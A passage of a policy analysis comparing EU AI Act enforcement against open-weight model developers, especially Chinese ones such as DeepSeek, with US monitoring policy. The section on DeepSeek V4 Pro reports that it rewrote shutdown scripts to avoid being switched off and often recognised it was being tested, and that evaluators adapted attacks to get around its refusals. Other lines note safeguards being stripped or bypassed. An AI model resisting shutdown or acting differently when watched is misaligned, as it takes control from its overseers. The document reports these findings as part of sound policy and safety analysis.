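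This could matter a good deal for open-weight developers, some of which are start-ups or universities with little revenue from their models. The Act's general penalties for AI systems give small companies the lower of the two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory face a fine of three times that amount. But the fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice.

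Some sources give other figures for the maximum fine. The Reuters report carried by Dunya News gives 7 per cent, which is the limit for banned AI practices, and Christoph gives 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. The current text of Article 101 sets one limit for all four grounds. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators use to put daily pressure on a company that won't comply, but it doesn't set a rate for them or say when the Commission may impose them.

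Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the evidence, although in many cases only its outside lawyers and experts may see confidential documents. If fined, the provider can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A fine does not affect the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but it can change what the developer, and others like it, do before the next release. It should work fairly well against a company that sells other services in Europe and expects to publish more models, but it gives much less incentive to a small team that has published its only model and has no money.

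The Commission must also show intent or negligence to impose a fine. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly before release, and an outsider later finds a dangerous capability that nobody knew how to test for. The Commission could still ask the developer to reduce the risk, but a fine would be hard to justify because the developer may have done nothing wrong. If the developer had skipped the tests to publish before a rival, the case for a large fine would be strong, because the developer would have exposed the public to a risk it could not undo.

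A developer that has broken the rules may also benefit from delay. The implementing regulation limits how long the Commission has to impose a fine, while people can keep using an open-weight model for many years. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that full enforcement also has to wait until August 2027 for models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

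### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office opened three reporting channels when enforcement began. The European Commission promises to treat reports made through any of them confidentially. The channels differ in who can use them and what they cover.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
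| Downstream provider channel | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | The provider of that model |
| Whistleblower Tool | People working with providers | AI systems and general-purpose models |

The Complaint Tool does not cover model providers as such. A researcher who finds that an open-weight model explains how to attack a water plant can write to the AI Office, but the report counts as a complaint under the tool only if it concerns an AI system that the Office supervises. The gap is odd because outsiders are better placed to find faults in an open-weight model than in almost any other.

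Article 89 gives companies that build on a model the right to complain about its provider. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions they think the provider has broken and their reasons. If it leads to proceedings, the Commission must let them give their views before closing the case. A company that builds on an exempt open-source model will have less to complain about, since the provider doesn't owe it documentation.

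The Whistleblower Tool may be the most useful of the three for open-weight models. Anyone can examine the published files, but they do not show whether the developer understated its training compute, ignored a bad test result or rushed the release. An employee might know all of this, ideally before publication. EU whistleblower protections cover people who report breaches of the Act, but these are unlikely to reassure an engineer in California or Hangzhou whose employer is outside the EU's reach.

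### Are there enough people?

Two press reports published within days of each other gave different staffing figures. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. These figures do not contradict each other, but they should not be added together, because some of the newcomers may work in that unit. Neither figure is the total for the AI Office.

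Critics think the Office needs many more staff. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models. In November 2026, Pour Demain, two other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about compute and test results.

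The Act makes providers carry out and pay for most of the testing, so the AI Office mainly has to judge whether they did it properly. It can also appoint outside experts and draw on the Scientific Panel, and it has hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. A team of 36 can read the replies of a few dozen companies and pursue two or three serious cases.

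The AI Office would struggle to do much more. The replies from more than 30 companies already work out to almost one company per person in the unit, and the number of models above the compute threshold may pass a hundred by the end of 2028. The Digital Omnibus has also given the Office more AI systems to supervise. Open weights save it time negotiating access, but it has to look for modified versions itself, and anyone can publish a new one without telling it. With a small staff, the Office could sensibly concentrate on the few strongest open-weight models before release, since almost all its powers are weaker afterwards.

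## DeepSeek and Moonshot: enforcing the Act against Chinese developers

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest in early December 2026, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which publishes its GLM models under the name Z.ai, also release large models with downloadable weights. The AI Act applies to all four companies much as it applies to Mistral, but some may have little in Europe that the EU could inspect or seize.

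### Why the Act applies

Article 2(1)(a) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Offering weights for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, so the Act applies to a company in Hangzhou even if it has no European office, customers or servers.

DeepSeek would find it hard to argue that it had kept its models out of Europe, because it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them anywhere. It also sells access to its models, so it could hardly claim it was not acting commercially.

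### The EU representative

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, takes the August requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies based outside the EU to have appointed a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose systemic risk.

DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models probably qualify for the exemption. Moonshot's position is slightly less clear. It released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The Commission lets a licence require credit but dislikes user thresholds, and this clause requires credit only above a user or revenue threshold. Alibaba offers some models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. The exemption cannot cover those, so Alibaba needs a representative if it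 supplies them in the EU.

Training compute could change the answer for any of these companies. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's blog, DeepSeek has not disclosed the training compute of V4, the model family it launched in April 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether V4 is in the upper tier.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) calls a similar duty in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, "an important enforcement lever". Its usefulness under the AI Act is limited, however, because the Commission fines the provider, not the representative, and the representative has no control over the model.

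### What is public about the four companies

Very little is public about how DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu comply, and most of the gaps have possible innocent explanations.

| Duty or step | Public record | Could a company lawfully have nothing to show? |
|---|---|---|
| EU representative under the AI Act | None of the four appears to have announced one | Yes, if its models qualify for the open-source exemption |
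| Training summary | None appears to have published one on the EU template | Yes, until August 2027, for models from before August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | The Commission lists none of the four as signatories | Yes, the Code is voluntary |
| Notification of systemic risk | The Commission does not appear to have published its list | Yes, if no model has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission keeps the notice confidential |
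| Replies to the August requests | The Commission has named no Chinese recipient and published no reply | Yes, companies send replies privately |

Outsiders can best judge compliance with the training summary duty, because the Act requires developers to publish the summary even for open-source models. DeepSeek has described its data in general terms. Its *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* explains how it trains its models, and Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* reports that the pre-training data came mainly from public online information and authorised third parties. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a company statement that V3's base model was trained only on web pages and e-books.

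The EU template requires more, including the names of a company's crawlers and the web domains it took the most text from. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to provide this for V3, but V4 has no transition period. A summary for V4 may exist on a little-noticed page, and the Commission has not publicly accused DeepSeek of failing to publish one.

Henna Virkkunen has confirmed only that some Chinese start-ups received requests. Because the requests covered both safety and copyright, knowing that a company received one would not show which problem, if any, it had.

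Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August. Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among them, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article suggests that developers fear that promoting open weights in Europe might hasten Chinese limits on exporting them. It also wrongly equates the 10^25 threshold with about 70 billion weights. Apertus has 70 billion and is well below the threshold.

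### If a developer ignores the EU

The Commission can fine a company in China, but it cannot easily collect the money. Its decisions are enforceable in EU member states, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a foreign regulator's penalty. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have similarly struggled to collect fines totalling more than €90 million from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company without an EU office.

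Alibaba would find it much harder to ignore a fine, because it runs data centres in Germany and sells to European consumers through AliExpress. Its turnover in the year to March 2025 was just under a trillion yuan, so if the Commission counted the whole group, the maximum fine of 3 per cent would be about 30 billion yuan, or more than €3 billion. The EU therefore has the most leverage over the Chinese developer with the largest European business, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

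Hosted services are easier to restrict than model weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, the ban was still in force a year later. The article describes the company's cooperation in Europe as reluctant and reactive, but says it took meaningful remedial steps. It suggests that DeepSeek may have been forum-shopping, or may have been a small company setting priorities while several regulators pressed it at once.

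In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office could also act through intermediaries. It supervises DeepSeek's chatbot as well as the model because the same company made both, and EU product rules let an authority ask online intermediaries to block a site that poses a serious risk if nothing else works. Neither measure would affect copies of the weights on people's own computers.

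The EU can also put pressure on European companies that build on a model. Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament in 2025 that the censorship built into DeepSeek's models conflicts with EU principles on free expression, and that a platform integrating them could breach the Digital Services Act (MLex, *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA’s freedom-of-expression rules*, 2025). From December 2027, national authorities will be able to act against high-risk products, such as a hiring tool that uses Qwen and fails the Act's accuracy or documentation requirements.

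This pressure is fairly indirect. A Dutch company that builds on an open Chinese model does not become the model's provider, so it does not have to write the missing training summary or test for systemic risk. The authority can demand that the company's product be safe, but the company can comply without DeepSeek changing anything. DeepSeek would feel pressure only if many customers left.

### What a restriction would cost European companies

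Those customers have strong reasons to stay. According to the Huxiu article, Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and is integrating Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal. The article also reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 per cent by moving to DeepSeek-V3.

Chinese open models appeal to European companies partly because of their cost and partly because a foreign government can't cut off weights on a company's own servers. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The US later lifted the controls, but European companies had seen that a foreign government could cut off a hosted model overnight. 虎嗅网 cites Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, who thinks Chinese open models are more attractive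 to Europe than ever but warns that Europe cannot rely on them. China is considering export limits of its own.

*DeepSeek*, a 2025 analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reported that European authorities also feared a race to the bottom on safety and possible use of R1 by the Chinese government for surveillance or military purposes. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, describes regulators' concern that companies may be unknowingly using Chinese models embedded in other open-source software.

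A restriction would probably do less damage than Floxy's figure suggests. Companies with their own copies could keep running them, since the MIT licence has no clause for revoking the rights, and others could switch to an open model from elsewhere, such as Mistral's Large 4. Companies would mainly lose future versions and the cheap hosted services, and they would have to spend time testing a replacement. That testing could take a long time for a company like Siemens, which has to support its software for years.

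The Commission therefore has reason to restrict a model only when it poses a serious danger, and to make smaller demands in other cases. Removing a popular model because its developer failed to publish a training summary would hurt European users more than the developer. Still, Virkkunen has said the Commission is ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

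### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek has set its own conditions for publishing weights. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy, which 程 (2026) describes in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. By the next day the document had gone from DeepSeek's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), a report by the news site Guancha based on copies saved by users. The report gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether the policy is final.

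In the policy, DeepSeek commits to open weights but decides separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer it as a hosted service. It may therefore approve a model for its website but not for download. DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It considers what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for each form of release reduce the risk enough.

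DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, and gives it a level in each area.

| Level | The model's capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
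| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

Rating each area separately matters because a model can be average overall and still lead in one dangerous skill. The red lines come from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. The red lines define unacceptable risk by the setting in which the model is used, the source of the threat and what the model enables. For each harm, DeepSeek records severity, likelihood, uncertainty and how much the model adds to existing risk, both alone and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not release the model.

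DeepSeek tests the model without the safety filters used in its online service before publishing any weights. For L2 models, it prefers safeguards that keep working after release. It also promises a model card with each release, stating the risks it assessed, the test results and its reasons for publishing.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business news service Yicai. Separate teams at DeepSeek evaluate safety and manage releases. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its analyses of safety margins.

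### How the levels would work for V4 Pro

A recent test of V4 Pro gives some idea of what the levels mean in practice. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate the August version but had no say over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area. That would put V4 Pro at L1 throughout, so DeepSeek could publish its weights after a standard assessment.

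A model rated L1 can still do harm. V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software flaws, although it could not carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12 per cent with them. These figures call for some caution because the model often recognised when it was being given this kind of test. When the evaluators adapted their attacks to get around its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

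L1 rests on the argument that a weaker model adds little risk when people can already download a stronger one. The argument is less convincing if the new model is cheaper to run or easier to strip of its refusals. Each L2 release also raises the score below which L1 applies, so the next developer can publish an equally dangerous model with fewer checks if it scores slightly lower.

The middle level is the most valuable part of the policy because it covers dangerous models that are less capable than the leading closed models and so may fall outside the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek would have to compare such a model with a red line before publishing it. L3 may rarely apply, because open models have usually lagged behind closed ones.

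### What EU law would ask in addition

If V4 or a successor has systemic risk, DeepSeek must meet the duties in Article 55, whatever its own policy requires. DeepSeek has not signed the Code of Practice. Its policy overlaps with the Code but is less strict in several places.

| Matter | DeepSeek's policy | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four areas | Much the same four, plus radiological and nuclear attacks and any other systemic risk the company finds |
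| Testing | Without the online filters | As strong as likely attackers could manage, including retraining the model |
| Existing models | A weaker model than the best open one gets the standard assessment | A rival's model rarely justifies a lighter assessment |
| Serious incidents | The ethics committee receives reports | The company reports to the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days at first |

The difference in testing is probably the most important for open weights. Removing a filter still leaves the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model, and a capable attacker would train those out. Concordia AI used the model only through an API, so it did not test the model with those refusals trained out either. Its report also appeared more than three months after the date in the model's version number, whereas the Code normally requires outside evaluation before release.

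DeepSeek's committee for approving releases might also need changes, because it includes people from the model and product teams. Separating evaluators from release managers helps, but under the Code's preferred arrangement, the executive who monitors risk has no role in research or product development.

If DeepSeek withheld an L3 model's weights, it would also lose the open-source exemption, which covers only models that people can download. To offer the model in the EU from its own servers, it would have to appoint a representative and write the full documentation, and the EU could restrict the service. The exemption probably wouldn't cover a model that strong anyway, because it excludes models with systemic risk.

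### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they will reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models, according to Guancha (观察者网). For open-weight models, this is more durable than a filter, but it also makes them less useful for cyber defence. Mistral instead improved Large 4's cyber skills before publishing the weights.

Tencent also had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). The timing of Tencent's tests is closer to what the Code calls for than the timing of DeepSeek's V4 Pro evaluation.

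Guancha's article mentions no similar step by Moonshot, which does not appear to have published a policy like DeepSeek's. If Moonshot used DeepSeek's levels, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a red-line analysis in every risk area where it led the other open models.

### Did EU rules cause the change?

No public evidence shows that DeepSeek wrote its policy because of the AI Act, but some similarities suggest it may have. DeepSeek uses the Act's term "systemic risk", and its four areas closely match the Code's. DeepSeek could easily have known about the Code's areas, since *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, listed cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control among the risks that providers must address. The policy also came three months after the Commission's requests, some of which went to Chinese companies.

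Concordia AI is another possible link. The AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on who should be allowed to evaluate models with systemic risk. Concordia AI therefore knows the EU rules well, but its attendance is weak evidence of DeepSeek's motives. The framework that DeepSeek took its red lines from first appeared in July 2025, the same month as the Code, and both drew on an international discussion of the same dangers.

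The evidence for a domestic cause is more specific. Chinese rules on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee with a chair and at least seven members. DeepSeek's committee has the same name and minimum size. China's leaders promised new and better AI laws after DeepSeek released R1, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Chow linked DeepSeek's earlier disclosure about training data to tighter oversight by Beijing.

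Domestic pressure does not always favour openness, however. DeepSeek had already assessed its models' risks to public safety and social stability without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute such secrecy to Beijing's caution. Chinese rules therefore explain the committee better than they explain the decision to publish. Customers abroad and the recent alarm about AI-assisted hacking may partly explain that decision.

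EU rules may have had some influence here, but if DeepSeek had mainly wanted to comply with them, a training summary for V4 would have been a more obvious first step.

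## The United States: monitoring without standing duties

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advises the US president on communications policy. On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, it recommended a different approach from the EU's: leaving open-weight releases unrestricted for the time being, watching for signs of danger, and preparing to act on them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) makes a detailed official case for this approach, but the United States has put only parts of it in place.

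### What NTIA recommended

President Biden ordered the study in October 2023. It covers "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Such a model might, for example, help non-experts make weapons or automate cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

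NTIA received 332 public comments and considered three options: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, or accepting and perhaps promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also thought a ban would prevent some of the research needed to settle the question.

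The programme has three steps:

- **Collect evidence.** The government should fund research, test models, and encourage or, where appropriate, compel audits and disclosures. This includes closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open ones later.
- **Evaluate it.** For each risk, officials should choose measurable warning signs and set thresholds for them in advance.
- **Act if necessary.** If the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits, the government could restrict the weights, allow only hosted access, or act elsewhere, such as on the sale of laboratory materials.

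An appendix illustrates the method with a grid for a model that helps somebody build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If only a specialist with a doctorate could build the weapon, using heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the model or the materials. If an average adult could build it even with heavily regulated materials, the only option in the grid is to restrict the model.

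This programme allows for compulsory audits and, eventually, bans, so it is less hands-off than its reputation suggests. It also depends on expertise the government did not have. NTIA said the United States could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

### Marginal risk

NTIA did not ask whether open-weight models are dangerous in general. It asked about their *marginal risk*, the risk that publishing the weights adds to what people can already do. To count, a risk must pass three comparisons:

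- It must be greater than the risk from similar models whose weights are private.
- It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It must go beyond the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA applies this comparison mainly to proposals to restrict weights, since withholding a new model achieves little if people can download an equivalent one.

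Suppose a new open-weight model can write convincing scam emails. The marginal risk is probably small, because closed models and older open models can write them too. Now suppose the model can guide a novice through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. The marginal risk is greater, because closed models block such requests, search results are not enough, and no earlier open model could do it.

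The idea is useful because it directs restrictions at cases where they would make a difference. Its weakness is that each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If each of ten releases raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous release, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by ten points. NTIA partly anticipated this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, but its three comparisons do not include the cumulative increase across releases.

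The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite approach to Chinese models, arguing that risk should be judged "in absolute terms", by what a model can do instead of how far it lags behind the leaders (CNAS, 2026). According to a Chinese translation carried by 虎嗅网, CNAS notes that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6. An analyst using marginal risk would first ask whether other available models score as well. If they do, restricting R1 would not help much, but the score might still be a reason to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA. The absolute measure is better for deciding whether society has a problem, and the marginal one for deciding whether withholding a particular model would solve it.

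### What exists in December 2026

The United States had its own notification duty for about a year under Biden's order, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, 2026) and has not replaced the notification duty. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to publish weights to developers.

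The federal government does test some models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates leading American models by agreement with their developers and can download open-weight models without asking. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST has more recently identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. These tests are a form of monitoring, but CAISI usually cannot begin testing a foreign open-weight model until its developer has published the weights.

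In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that creates a voluntary route to earlier testing. It gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Ropes & Gray point out that the order expressly rules out using these provisions to require licensing or approval for developing or publishing models.

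Unlike a compute threshold, the classified test measures a dangerous ability directly. However, it covers only cyber risks, and a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could make companies feel obliged to join the voluntary process. Companies with federal contracts seem more likely to feel that pressure than those that only publish weights.

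### An improvised restriction

The government has restricted models despite having no licensing system. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the order came after Amazon researchers claimed to have bypassed the models' safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the claim.

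The legal basis is also disputed, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server does not receive the software. Publishing weights online does send them abroad, so an export order against a planned open release might be easier to defend. But the order would have to come before publication, since US export rules generally exempt published software. Developers would also argue that the First Amendment protects publication, as some of NTIA's commenters did.

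Rasser concludes that the United States needs an agency with a regular process for checking such claims and proportionate remedies for real problems. The episode supports that conclusion, because a government that cannot demand information in advance may still act, but only on the information it happens to receive.

### State laws

California has the best-known state law on frontier models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether or not their weights are public. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers of covered models normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

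Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that California, like the EU, counts later training toward a model's compute total. It also describes an Illinois law, passed in July 2026, that lists development as a trigger for legal duties and requires annual outside audits of large companies. But in both states, the main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

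These state laws may not last in their present form. A bipartisan draft bill released in June would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026), and the Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. For now, state laws impose most of the standing duties on American developers.

### The industry letter and the House report

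Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, opposes "premature restrictions" on open weights. More than 270 organisations had signed it by early August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Nous Research, but not Anthropic.

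The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms use advanced AI without depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They concede that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. To address this, they propose testing and safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

AI News notes that the letter does not respond to any particular bill and that companies such as Nvidia and Dell have a commercial interest in open models, because they sell more hardware when there are more models to run. That interest is a reason to check their economic claims carefully, but it does not weaken the point about defenders, which many security researchers with no commercial interest also make.

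Four months later, the Republican chairs of two House committees expressed much more concern in a report, mainly about Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announces the findings of a joint investigation that began in April. The committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, for documents about their use of Chinese open-weight models. DoorDash had also signed the industry letter.

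The most important evidence for open-weight policy concerns how quickly open models match restricted ones. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model and a Chinese hacking tool to breach several South Korean banks.

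The chairs made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, an "AI bill of materials" that shows which models a product contains, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A bill with similar aims advanced in Congress in September. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

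Federal policy is therefore becoming stricter about where an open model comes from, but not about how dangerous it is. Origin matters for some risks, such as hidden censorship or dependence on a foreign supplier. It matters much less for criminal misuse, because someone who wants help with an exploit can use a Chinese or an American model equally well.

### The two approaches compared

The United States has not fully adopted NTIA's plan, so the table shows the recommendation and current practice separately.

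| Question | European Union | NTIA's recommendation | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts scrutiny? | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | A warning sign that passes a threshold for a particular risk | CAISI's choice of models to test, the NSA's cyber test for volunteers, or state thresholds |
| Who must supply information? | The provider | Developers, if the government has authority to compel them | No developer under a general federal duty; some under state laws |
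| When does government learn of a model? | Within two weeks of the provider knowing it will cross the threshold, possibly before training | From tests of closed models, before open ones catch up | Before release if the developer volunteers, otherwise usually at release |
| What can it order? | Information, access, risk mitigation, restriction or recall, with fines | Restrictions on weights or other measures, subject to legal authority | No general federal power over models; export orders on a disputed basis |
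| Whom does it reach? | Providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are | Developers, hosting sites and others, such as suppliers of dangerous materials | Volunteers, companies under US export rules and developers covered by state laws |

NTIA's plan would let the government require hosting sites to remove restricted weights, whereas the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models impose no duties on hosts.

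### One model under both systems

Suppose an American company plans an open-weight model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, and will train it on 67 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 67 trillion ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

The company has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. It will publish the weights worldwide under Apache 2.0 and sell a hosted version in Europe and the United States.

On 4 January 2027, the company approves the training plan and now knows that the model will cross the EU threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 18 January. The AI Office can then ask whether the company means to publish the weights and what it will test. In the United States, the company has no federal duty to report anything. California's SB 53 does not apply because its threshold is two and a half times the model's compute, and Biden's revoked executive order would not have covered the model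 either.

The company trains the model from 1 February to 11 May. At a steady pace, the model passes 10^25 FLOP after about 25 days. In the EU, the company must then assess systemic risks and protect the weights from theft. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, since the largest known training runs have used more than ten times as much compute, but it must meet the duties until the Commission agrees. American officials may hear about the training run from the press or the company.

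**Testing (May and June)** In May the company's engineers find that a little further training turns the model into a capable hacking tool. EU law requires the company to evaluate the model and mitigate the risk, and the Commission could fine it for ignoring the result. The company could offer the NSA early access under the June 2026 order, but it decides that its model is too far behind the leading ones to justify the delay.

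On 1 July, the company publishes the weights, which requires no approval in the EU or the United States. If the AI Office had learned of the May result and considered the case urgent, it could have tried to block the EU release with interim measures. If nobody had told it, the release would go ahead in the EU as in the United States. Once the weights are public, the AI Office and CAISI can both download the model and test it.

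In September, outside researchers find the same hacking ability and publish their results. The AI Office can demand the company's May test records, formally evaluate the model, and order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. CAISI can confirm the researchers' findings and warn the public, but it cannot demand the records. A congressional committee could request or subpoena them, but that would probably take longer and depend on the committee's interest.

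**By 1 January 2028, six months after release,** a gang has used a modified copy of the model against several hospitals. Neither the EU nor the US can recover the copies. Once the company learns that its model was involved, it must report the incident in the EU, and the Commission can fine it for its conduct before release. In the US, SB 53 does not require the company to report the incident. American prosecutors can pursue the gang under ordinary hacking laws, which Trump's order directs them to prioritise when criminals use AI.

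The EU rules would have given officials more than five months' notice and a right to the records. These are substantial advantages, but the AI Office has to act on the notice, and the notification does not have to include much more than a compute estimate.

The US approach would look better in this comparison if the model had been harmless. In the EU, the company would have paid for a full set of systemic-risk assessments, perhaps for a model no more capable than open ones already available. NTIA's third comparison would have shown that such a model was a poor candidate for restrictions.

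### The case for monitoring first

The harms of restricting open weights are fairly certain, whereas many of the benefits depend on predictions. Researchers without their own models need weights to study how models work and fail. Small companies need them to compete with firms that can afford to train a model. NTIA also warned that restrictions could move talent and investment to more permissive countries, and that the risks would remain if those countries kept publishing weights. This argument is more persuasive in 2026 than it was in 2024 because Chinese open models are now strong. If the United States alone banned open weights, Kimi and DeepSeek would remain available in other countries, and people in the United States could probably still get them.

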